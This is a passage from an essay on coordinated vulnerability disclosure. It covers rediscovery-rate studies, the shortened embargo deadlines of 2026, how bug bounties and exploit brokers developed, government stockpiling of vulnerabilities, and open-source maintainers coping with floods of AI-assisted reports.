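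If the supply of vulnerabilities is that large, removing one hardly slows an attacker down, and announcing it endangers everyone who has yet to install the patch. On a mailing list in June 2004, Rescorla argued that if a well-meaning finder tells nobody about a bug, there is no reason to expect any break-ins from it. Thor Lancelot Simon, another subscriber, replied that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla conceded that rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. His argument depends on the answer, because if nobody else is going to find a vulnerability, it may be safest to keep it secret permanently.

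Andy Ozment replied with data in 2005. According to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), he checked Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that the company had credited more than one finder for just under 8% of vulnerabilities on average. Some of those finders may have been working together, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because a second finder had only a short time to earn a credit. Ozment also found that people reported fewer vulnerabilities over time in the old code of OpenBSD, an operating system. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other programs may not improve in the same way.

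Later evidence from web browsers also goes against Rescorla. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) measured how hard vulnerabilities in Chromium and Firefox were to find by how likely they were to be rediscovered, and concluded that finding and patching vulnerabilities makes the remaining ones harder for attackers to find. Rescorla was right that the benefit needed proof, but keeping vulnerabilities secret forever now looks like poor advice for heavily searched software.

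### How often do two people find the same vulnerability?

In 2017 two groups published estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered, and the estimates differed by a factor of two or more. Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 vulnerabilities from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encrypted connections. Nearly all were of high or critical severity. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it, which was true of 340, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure represents only two vulnerabilities out of 57.

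These figures correct an earlier estimate. Three months before, *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) had reported that people independently find 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. But many "duplicates" in Chrome's records turned out to come from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same thing twice. The estimate fell after the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand.

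The other group, at the research organisation RAND, studied a small private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities. In an average year, 5.76% of them became public because somebody else found them, and over periods of 90 days or less the figure was under 1%. The average time between private discovery and public disclosure was 6.9 years, according to a RAND press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. RAND concluded that disclosing a vulnerability might give users only modest protection.

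The two groups asked different questions. RAND asked how long an intelligence agency could expect to keep a vulnerability to itself before it became public. Herr and colleagues asked how often a second person reports the same vulnerability to a vendor. They also studied different vulnerabilities. Many people search Chrome and Android, often with the same tools and in the hope of a reward, so they tend to find the same flaws. Someone building a private stock of zero-days would presumably prefer ones that are harder to find.

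Neither count is complete. Few people bother to report a vulnerability again once a patch is out, so Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only until then. For some open-source projects, that window may be as short as seven days. Vendors also forget to record duplicates. Two teams found Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet the project's records credit only one. Criminals and spies do not report what they find, so their discoveries would probably be missing from both datasets.

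This last gap is the most serious, because a second discovery harms users only when the second finder is hostile. The 2023 browser study found that the vulnerabilities attackers exploit differ significantly from those that bounty hunters and vendors' own teams find. The chance that two friendly researchers find the same vulnerability is therefore a rough guide to the chance that an attacker also finds it, and it is hard to say whether that estimate is too high or too low.

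### What the rates imply over 90 days

If the chance of rediscovery in a year is *r*, and it is spread evenly over the year, the chance within *t* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365). For a monthly rate, 30 replaces 365. The table applies this formula to RAND's estimate, to a rate near the top of the range Herr and colleagues found, and to a much higher rate that is purely an assumption.

| Chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
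|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20% a year | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 20% a month | 20% | 36% | 49% |

At either of the 2017 rates, a 90-day embargo seems worthwhile, because the vendor gets three months to work and the chance that somebody else finds the vulnerability in that time is only about 1% or 5%. At 20% a month, that chance rises to nearly 50%. Nobody has measured a rate that high across a broad set of software, but a rate around that level would explain why finders no longer trust 90 days of silence.

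Spreading rediscoveries evenly over time is a simplification. RAND measured less than 1% over 90 days, where the formula gives 1.4%. In the data from Herr and colleagues, rediscoveries came early. For Chrome, 6.9% of vulnerabilities had a second finder within a month and 10.2% within a year. For Android, it was 13.9% and 21.9%. If most second finders turn up in the first month, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 reduces the danger by less than the table suggests. But some of this early clustering probably appears only because people stop reporting a vulnerability once the vendor has patched it.

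A shorter deadline can also backfire if the vendor misses it. Suppose a vendor would patch on day 80 under a 90-day deadline and on day 35 under a 30-day deadline, and that any attacker who finds the vulnerability uses it every day until the patch. If the chance of discovery is 20% a month, the long deadline gives users an expected 20 days or so of secret attacks. The short one gives them about three, followed by five days in which the vulnerability is public and unpatched. The short deadline does less harm overall only if a public day is less than about 3.3 times as damaging as a day of secret attacks. For widely used software, a public day could easily be worse than that. At RAND's rate, the long deadline gives users an expected half a day of secret attacks, and five public days would be much more harmful.

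If the same vendor patches on day 30, the short deadline is clearly better at any of these rates. So a high rate of rediscovery justifies a short deadline only if vendors can also patch faster.

### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

Project Zero's new policy, which it calls "Full X", removes nearly all negotiation. The team publishes the details *X* days after reporting a vulnerability, and *X* falls from 90 to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The policy also drops the extra days that Google introduced after its 2015 quarrel with Microsoft, so if a vendor's patch were due two days after the deadline, the team would again publish the details before the patch came out.

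One reason Silvanovich gave was that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, help attackers find vulnerabilities and make it more likely that several people find the same one. The team no longer waits 30 days after a patch, because attackers now learn so much from the patch itself that the wait mostly gave users a false sense of secrecy. Another reason was that agreeing with a vendor on whether a vulnerability was fixed sometimes took several messages, and Project Zero now reports too many vulnerabilities to keep doing that.

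Before deciding, the team consulted the vendors it reports to most often. They worried most that an immediate cut would reveal unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that engineers would rush to fix what Project Zero had reported while worse vulnerabilities reported by others waited, and that some vendors might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying.

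Project Zero's staged timetable seems a reasonable answer to the first and third of these worries. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still does some good in the short term. The worry about priorities is harder to answer, because vendors will put a finder's bugs first if its deadline is stricter than everyone else's. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will eventually fix everything quickly. Until they do, some of Project Zero's success may come from vendors delaying fixes for bugs reported by finders with less power to embarrass them.

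Three days later the AI developer Anthropic, which uses its own models to look for vulnerabilities, announced a faster change. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for vulnerabilities of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The new periods apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer does not respond, Anthropic will aim to involve a coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch, it will withhold the full technical details for 30 days instead of 45. Project Zero had just abandoned a similar wait because it considered it pointless, so the two organisations disagree about how much a patch reveals.

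Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether a vulnerability's severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero refuses to consider it, because a severe vulnerability is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix severe ones. Both views have some merit. Severity increases the damage from secret attacks, which is a reason to hurry the vendor, but it also increases the damage if the deadline passes before the vulnerability is fixed.

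Anthropic wrote that the old policies assumed bugs would be fixed at human speed and were unlikely to be rediscovered, and that neither assumption holds now. It reported more rediscovery, but neither it nor Project Zero gave a rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the rate is closer to 20% a year or 20% a month, which matters a great deal in judging whether a 30-day deadline is right.

The same announcement suggests that repairs have not kept up. Some severe vulnerabilities had already passed Anthropic's existing 90-day deadline, but instead of publishing them, the company gave their maintainers 30 more days. To help maintainers meet the shorter deadlines, Anthropic promises to include a patch or a temporary protection with its reports where it can, and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. The shorter deadlines do not apply to vulnerabilities that a model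 has found and no person has reviewed.

Some flaws take a long time to fix even when vendors are under pressure. Project Zero extended its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, which were weaknesses in how processors predict which instructions they will need next. Chip makers, operating system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had to change their products, and nobody could simply replace the processors already in use. The embargo was necessary but risky, because several other research teams independently found the same weaknesses before publication in January 2018. Silvanovich says Project Zero will continue to make rare exceptions like this. Anthropic will also negotiate the disclosure date for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws in a technical standard that many products follow.

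### Should AI-found vulnerabilities have an embargo at all?

Some open-source maintainers have begun to ask whether even a short embargo is worth the effort. Stanley (2026) raised the question in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source software vulnerabilities. His projects were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models, and he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat their discoveries and to give up on embargoes for these reports. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so one researcher's discovery might reach somebody else through a model.

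Greg Dahlman replied the same day that the worry about training was probably misplaced. Embargoes on vulnerabilities disclosed to these lists last 14 days at most, far less time than it takes to train a large model. He also thought it mattered which model had found the vulnerability, because far more people could repeat a search run with a small free model on a Mac Mini than one on which Anthropic had spent tens of thousands of dollars.

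I think this is the most useful test proposed in the exchange, though a discovery can move from the expensive group to the cheap one as small models improve. Dahlman also wanted to save interruptions to maintainers for real emergencies. Language models have reduced the work of finding vulnerabilities more than the work of fixing them. Publishing at once interrupts maintainers who are already behind, and it does not produce a patch sooner.

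In May Alan Coopersmith, who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, added that other maintainers facing similar floods seemed to agree with Stanley. He cited the developers of the Linux kernel and of three programs that run much of the internet's address system.

When Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, he told new members that a vulnerability report was unlike any other message from the public. The finder was offering a rare insight and keeping it confidential, so the team owed them a prompt answer and credit. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that both the insight and the confidentiality have lost most of their value, because maintainers and attackers can run the same models. The hard part now is working out which of the many possible vulnerabilities flagged by a model are real.

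He adds that attackers probably have the same difficulty, which is a reason to be more careful about dropping embargoes than he is. A public report would help an attacker with a thousand unconfirmed suspicions by identifying one that works. Secrecy may no longer hide the existence of a vulnerability very well, but it can still keep attackers from learning what someone else has confirmed.

A project whose code ends up in many products also has no obvious way to decide which companies to include in an embargo. Open Source Security (2026), a site about the safety of open-source software, declared in May that "the age of security embargoes is over", and it advises anyone who builds software to expect no advance warning.

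Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has adopted a more limited version of this idea by asking people to report vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in its public tracker, like ordinary bugs. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) urged other projects to do something similar, because they receive more reports than they can handle and this would remove some of the load. Older data give the policy some support. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that a second person found 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades. Less damaging vulnerabilities are therefore less likely to stay secret, so curl gives up little by having them reported publicly.

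Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux to businesses, defends embargoes. It warns in *Understanding security embargoes at Red Hat* that if someone publishes a severe vulnerability before a patch exists, attackers can use it while customers have no defence. Writing for the company, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case and says specialists are still needed to confirm that a vulnerability is real, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves.

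Red Hat has a commercial interest in early notice, which helps it have updates ready for paying customers on the day a vulnerability becomes public. Its argument still holds for severe vulnerabilities that take a lot of work to find, but it is weaker for the many less serious ones that Stanley and Bressers had in mind, because keeping those secret may take more effort than it is worth.

### OpenAI's five stages

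In October 2026 the PHP2Shell vulnerabilities provided an example of rediscovery. Calif, a security company, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find one of the two main flaws, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the two-month response with Kaminsky's repair of the internet's address system in 2008. She expects many more cases that involve numerous organisations at once, as people use AI to examine the same basic software.

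OpenAI drew on the PHP response for a plan that covers critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the vulnerability and write a fix. They also set advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, and a security company might write rules that block attacks.
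3. The group brings in governments. In the PHP case these included the White House and the American cybersecurity agency CISA.
4. Once the fix and the date are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people to install it.

Maintainers make the final decision about who learns of a vulnerability early. OpenAI suggests that they consider how many people an organisation protects or helps to protect, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can keep a secret. Each participant would receive only the information its job requires, which for some would include a working exploit.

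This is a different response to the problem Project Zero described. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, it helps to have defences in place before the patch appears, which means telling more people beforehand. But each extra person told could leak the vulnerability, and someone else may find it while they prepare. The PHP response ran into both difficulties, since Chainguard released its fixes early and attacks reportedly began before the official patches.

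OpenAI's plan allows for this by having the group reconsider its timetable after a leak, an attack, a stalled repair or a public patch that reveals the flaw. The plan sets no standard length for the embargo. OpenAI has asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long it should be, and how to weigh early warning for many organisations against the risk that one of them will leak the information.

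## What did bug bounties change, and who kept selling elsewhere?

Under the rules that hackers and vendors wrote between 2000 and 2003, someone who waited for a patch before publishing a vulnerability could expect little besides public credit. Over the following decade, many large technology companies began to pay bug bounties, which are rewards for privately reported vulnerabilities. The bounties gave many people a reason to look for flaws and report them to the vendor. But brokers could still offer far more for the best ones, and a government that wanted to keep a vulnerability secret had no reason to report it for a bounty.

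### From T-shirts to a cardboard sign

In October 1995 Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for people who found faults in the test version of its next web browser. According to the press release, copied to the cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy as *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), the first person to identify a major security bug would get $1,000, and others could earn merchandise. Within a week the list had a thread called *Netscape rewards are an insult* (1995), in which one subscriber complained that the company expected real experts to do its testing for a T-shirt.

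Few vendors copied Netscape, and the next regular buyers were security companies. *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) collects the memories of people who ran these programmes or sold to them. iDefense, which sold corporate customers warnings about threats, began buying vulnerabilities from outsiders in 2002. It reported them to the vendors and told its own customers in the meantime. Pedram Amini, whom iDefense hired to check submissions, remembers that some were hardly worth testing. The company kept paying and publishing advisories so that people would see that it really paid.

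The Zero Day Initiative started in 2005 on much the same model, and Amini worked there too. He recalls three researchers in three parts of the world submitting the same bug at around the same time. Programmes like these did not quite fit coordinated disclosure, because although the vendor got private notice, companies that paid iDefense heard about the vulnerability before everyone else did.

In August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, which had inherited Netscape's browser code, offered $500 for each critical vulnerability. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) credits the money to a Linux company and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth. Lucas Adamski, who worked on security at Mozilla, told Fisher that people argued over the idea because volunteers who wrote new features got nothing. One answer was that vulnerabilities, unlike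 features, already had an underground market.

Pwn2Own, a hacking contest at the CanSecWest conference in Vancouver, began in 2007 after another quarrel with a vendor, Apple. Dragos Ruiu, who ran the conference, had sent Apple an advance copy of a talk about vulnerabilities in its products, and Apple's lawyers sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. Ruiu then put a MacBook in a room, invited reporters, and promised the laptop to whoever hacked it. The Zero Day Initiative added $10,000 for the details of the vulnerability used. Dino Dai Zovi, who found the winning vulnerability, says he entered to show off and let a friend keep the laptop.

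Charlie Miller prepared two exploits for Apple's Safari browser for a later contest, but learned a week beforehand that each person could win only once. He would not give the second exploit to criminals and saw no benefit to himself in reporting it to Apple, so he told nobody. Since hardly anyone knew he was keeping quiet, he was unlikely to be criticised for it. The exploit still worked a year later, and he won again with it. During that year, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it against Safari's users.

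In 2009 Miller, Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign at CanSecWest that read "No More Free Bugs". They argued that vendors paid their own employees for the same work. Others soon called them extortionists. Miller says that many people he talked to stopped reporting bugs, and that about nine months later he realised the campaign had backfired. Vendors who received fewer reports released fewer patches, so their products looked safer. Withholding reports did not embarrass vendors in front of customers the way the L0pht's exploits had ten years earlier.

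### The vendors start paying

Google began paying for vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, in 2010. Chris Evans, who led Chrome security and later announced Project Zero, says in *Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021) that most of the work was finding out how a large corporation could pay individuals. He said money "wasn't used to buy silence," and Google let bounty hunters publish whatever they liked.

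Facebook followed with its own bounty. It had been hiring outside specialists to attack its site every week, and they found about 80 vulnerabilities in a year. The bounty opened on a Friday, and by Monday morning Facebook had about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Microsoft took longer, partly because one of its executives had said publicly in 2008 that the company would never pay for vulnerabilities while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, a Microsoft employee, wanted it to start paying. While she was on maternity leave, Google began paying $5,000 for certain Windows vulnerabilities because hunters were using them to attack Chrome. At first she had more success arguing for a prize for new methods of defence. When colleagues asked why the prize should be $200,000 rather than $100,000, she replied that Microsoft spent more than $100,000 on its party at the hacker conferences in Las Vegas. Microsoft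 launched its first bounties in 2013.

Smaller companies lacked the staff and the confidence to run their own bounty programmes. On a trip to Melbourne, Casey Ellis heard customer after customer say that they were unsure about trusting hackers, could not talk to the entire internet, doubted they could fix everything, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. He founded Bugcrowd to handle this for them. Alex Rice, who had helped to run Facebook's programme, started HackerOne with three Dutch security testers who had found a vulnerability at each of 100 technology companies and had mostly failed when they tried to report them. These platforms made it much easier to receive reports and send payments, but companies still had to do the repairs, and Rice says that some of HackerOne's early customers could not cope with the number of vulnerabilities that came in.

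### How a bounty works

A bounty starts with a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw for which the vendor will pay. Google sorts its open-source projects into tiers and pays significantly more for a vulnerability in a "flagship" project. A researcher who tests outside the scope may earn nothing and may also lose the vendor's promise not to sue.

The hunter has to prove that the flaw is real, usually with a small program or a set of steps that reproduces it. Someone then triages the report by checking it, judging how serious it is and passing it to the right engineers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes this process at curl, the data-transfer program Stenberg leads, while it still paid bounties. Seven maintainers handled three or four reports a week, and on average one of them answered within the first hour. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved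 ordinary bugs to the public tracker. For the small fraction that were vulnerabilities, they agreed on the severity with the finder and worked out a first patch together.

If two hunters report the same vulnerability, the vendor normally pays only the first. This gives hunters a reason to report quickly, because anyone who holds a discovery for a year, as Miller did, risks losing the payment. It also means that someone can spend weeks on a real vulnerability and get nothing. The payment usually depends on severity, and since the vendor makes the final decision on severity, it largely decides how much it owes.

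Some vendors also require researchers to keep quiet in exchange for a bounty. In 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh found a vulnerability in Zoom's video-calling program for the Mac, which had millions of users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He declined, gave the company 90 days to fix the problem, and published when it had not. Zoom fixed it after a good deal of bad press. If he had signed, Zoom would have faced no deadline, so agreements like this let a vendor pay to avoid the pressure that makes coordinated disclosure work.

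### What hunters say they want

The most careful study of hunters' motives is *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, which Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023. They first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, and condensed the answers into 54 factors. A second group of 159 hunters, perhaps half a dozen of whom were also in the first, rated each factor on a seven-point scale. They also interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes.

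Averaging the ratings would assume that "very important" is exactly as far from "moderately important" as it is from "extremely important". Akgul and colleagues avoided this by looking only at which of two factors a hunter had rated higher. They estimated a worth, π, for each factor, such that the probability of a hunter preferring factor *j* to factor *k* is:

π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*)

The ten benefits of bug hunting came out as follows.

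| Benefit | Worth |
|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 |
| Learning | 0.170 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 |
| Protection from legal action | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 |
| Career | 0.091 |
| Community | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 0.048 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 |

On these numbers, a hunter would rank money above learning only about 53% of the time, but above reputation about 80%. T-shirts ranked last.

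When choosing between programmes, hunters cared most about scope, even more than the size of the reward, because a wide scope gives them more chances to find something. Their worst complaints were about vendors who answered slowly or not at all, followed by disputes over how much a bug was worth. Limits on publication ranked fairly low among the complaints. Yet hunters rated reading other people's published reports as one of a platform's most useful features, and 18 of the 24 interviewees said they learned that way. Hunters may not mind keeping a single report private, but they would lose much of what they learn from if every vendor required it.

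Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, also interviewed hunters and reached a harsher view. They describe bounty hunting as piecework in which companies pay by the bug, on widely varying terms, and hunters lack the job security and access that in-house security staff have. They warn that a badly designed programme can help a company keep releasing faulty software, because a global pool of workers without secure jobs will find the faults later.

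The incomes Akgul and colleagues recorded give this some support. Of the 115 people in the larger survey whose earnings they list, 90 made less than $30,000 a year from bounties. Most worked on bounties for less than 20 hours a week, and flexibility was among the attractions. Having another income makes a good deal of difference to whether this is a pleasant sideline or precarious labour. The survey is probably weak evidence about people who sell their discoveries elsewhere, because the team recruited most participants from those who had recently published a report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd.

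### Why not sell to a broker?

Exploit brokers buy vulnerabilities, usually with working exploits, and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2019, the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2024, another broker, Crowdfense, advertised between $5 million and $7 million for an equivalent attack on an iPhone.

Vendors have raised their own top prices. In 2025, Apple announced a maximum of $2 million, with bonuses that could take a payment above $5 million. Google's largest Android reward had risen to $1.5 million by May 2026 (Paganini, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Most bounties are far smaller. Google paid a record total of over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000 each, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

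The two sets of prices are for different goods. A broker wants a reliable attack, which may combine several vulnerabilities, and wants nobody else to have it. Adamski said Mozilla knew that underground buyers might pay $100,000 or more where it paid $500, but that the seller had to turn the bug into a working attack, which is a lot of tedious work. Mozilla also thought some people would have qualms about doing so. Brokers often pay in instalments that stop if the vendor patches the vulnerability, so the advertised sum is a maximum. They have no interest in most of what hunters find, because hardly any government will pay for something like a flaw in an online shop's refund page.

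Selling to criminals is dangerous as well as illegal. Dai Zovi told Fisher that anyone who does so should assume they have become an accomplice to cybercrime. He said that by about 2000 Russian organised crime was behind much of that cybercrime, and that the people involved were willing to kill. A bounty is legal income, and a hunter can mention it in a job interview.

Bounties could therefore attract reports without matching brokers' prices, as long as they offered enough to people who did not want to sell a weapon or had found nothing a broker would want. The disclosure norm and the bounty have always been weak incentives to report for someone who can break into a current iPhone alone and does not care who uses the result. Few people fit that description, but they find some of the most harmful vulnerabilities.

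Brokers also took part in events meant to draw vulnerabilities away from them. Chaouki Bekrar, who later founded Zerodium, brought a team from his earlier company VUPEN to Pwn2Own. The organiser Aaron Portnoy said Bekrar "gamed the contest" in ways the rules did not cover.

### Governments that keep vulnerabilities

Intelligence agencies, police forces and armies use vulnerabilities to break into other people's systems, and they lose that ability when the vendor fixes the flaw. In the United States, officials decide which vulnerabilities to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that obtains a vulnerability that isn't public submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce. The board weighs how many people use the product,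 and how badly an attacker could hurt them, against the vulnerability's value for spying or other operations. The government normally tells the vendor within seven business days of a decision to disclose, and the board reviews any decision to keep a vulnerability secret every year.

The process has a large gap because a contract with a private seller or a foreign partner can restrict what the government may disclose. A broker can therefore insist on terms that keep a vulnerability from the vendor. The National Security Agency (NSA) said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its own review. That figure gives every vulnerability equal weight, and an agency would presumably keep the most useful ones.

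The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, its very useful exploit for Windows network file sharing, for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with other stolen NSA tools. On 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and demanded a ransom for each victim's files. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

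Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, partly blamed WannaCry on the government's stockpiling of vulnerabilities. In the NSA's defense, Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and WannaCry, like the worms of 2001, mostly harmed people who had not installed the available patch. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, far more computers would have had the fix by the time the exploit leaked. RAND's low rediscovery rate is also a weaker reason to keep vulnerabilities secret because exploits can be stolen, as EternalBlue was.

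Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report a vulnerability to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also restrict publication before a patch exists, and forbid people to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Some of these rules resemble coordinated disclosure written into law, but the state learns about vulnerabilities before a fix exists, when its own hackers could use them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting requirement probably explained why attackers based in China were using more zero-days.

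In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a very widely used logging library, and reported it privately to the volunteers who maintained the library. Security researchers elsewhere would have regarded that as the right thing to do, but the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

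### When reports became cheap

Bug bounties depended on convincing reports taking effort to write. Language models made such reports easy to write before they became good at finding vulnerabilities. By 2025 people were sending curl long, plausible reports of problems that did not exist, in the hope of being paid. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and shamed them publicly, which helped a little.

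The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

Curl returned to HackerOne's reporting system in March, without rewards, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the junk reports had gone. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all with help from AI, and 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share as high as before language models or slightly higher. Ending the bounty may have helped, but the models had also improved. In October Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid between $100 and $31,337, until 2027 because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according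 to a statement quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. The contrast with curl suggests that money attracts bad reports, though Google's programme covered many more projects and the two may not be comparable.

Curl's experience also suggests that finders will report bugs to a vendor without payment when bugs have become easy to find. This helps users but exhausts maintainers. In May, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl now received more than one report a day and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. By late October, curl received about ten on some days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. When people advised him to ignore the "slop", Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answered that the reports were typically accurate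 and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI had found them would betray curl's users.

This is why curl began handling its less serious vulnerabilities in public on 26 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them. He hopes that outsiders will share the work and catch incomplete fixes before a release, since people with AI tools already examine every fix as soon as curl announces it. He had considered dismissing the least serious reports, but finders can appeal to the organisations that run CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and someone else would then list the flaw anyway.

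Other programmes now pay less for routine discoveries or have made them harder to submit. In March, Google began demanding stronger proof for open-source reports (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). Soon afterwards, the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had funded to reward discoveries in open-source code, stopped taking submissions. It had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012 (CSO Online, *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, 2026). Google also set the basic payment for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome at $500, the sum Mozilla had offered in 2004. Researchers told SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards were now a tenth of their previous level. In July, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, split its bounty into public and private schemes after it too received a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures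 bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026).

Payments for difficult discoveries, by contrast, have risen. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts to researchers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and had accelerated since, according to *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). In the company's survey, 68% of hunters said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Many now look for flaws in how a business works, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Models find these flaws less reliably. OpenAI raised its top bounty to $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Sprague sells bounty programmes and so has an interest in saying that they have a future, but her figures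 are hard to reconcile with a general collapse.

Moussouris, Ryan Ellis and two researchers at MIT once proposed that defenders pay for the tools that find bugs instead of buying bugs one at a time. eWeek covered the idea in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*. AI companies now provide something close to this for free. In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities (44 rated low and one medium) and 23 ordinary bugs. Many came with a suggested patch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) thought that 45 at once was a lot, but that other people with capable models would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately if curl had not asked for the scan.

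## Why did the norm hold among people who distrusted authority?

Bug bounties came too late to be the main reason researchers warn vendors first. Microsoft, the vendor that hackers had fought hardest, paid none until 2013, and by then giving notice was ordinary practice. Other explanations are that researchers kept the power to publish, that hackers helped write the rules, that waiting brought credit and jobs, or that the law and official standards pressured people to comply. The norm may also only look strong because the people who rejected it are no longer visible. These explanations imply different things about who complies and what makes them stop.

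### What researchers told NTIA

The most useful survey comes from a volunteer group that NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, brought together in 2015. The group questioned 414 researchers in 51 countries and 285 companies that make or run technology. According to NTIA's 2016 *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% of the researchers usually coordinated in some way. Most went straight to the vendor, and about a quarter used a third party, such as CERT/CC or a bounty platform. Only 4% usually published without warning the vendor, and another 4% usually told nobody.

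The 92% is probably too high for finders as a whole. The group recruited respondents through the press, social media, personal contacts and industry associations, and warned that most would have dealt with disclosure before. Someone who sold exploits to a broker had little reason to take part. The questionnaire also asked about usual behaviour, so a person who coordinated nine reports and published the tenth would count as a coordinator.

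The answers are better evidence of what cooperative researchers wanted from vendors.

| What researchers expected | Share |
|---|---|
| To hear when the vendor had fixed the flaw | 95% |
| Communication during the investigation | 70% |
| A chance to test the fix | 57% |
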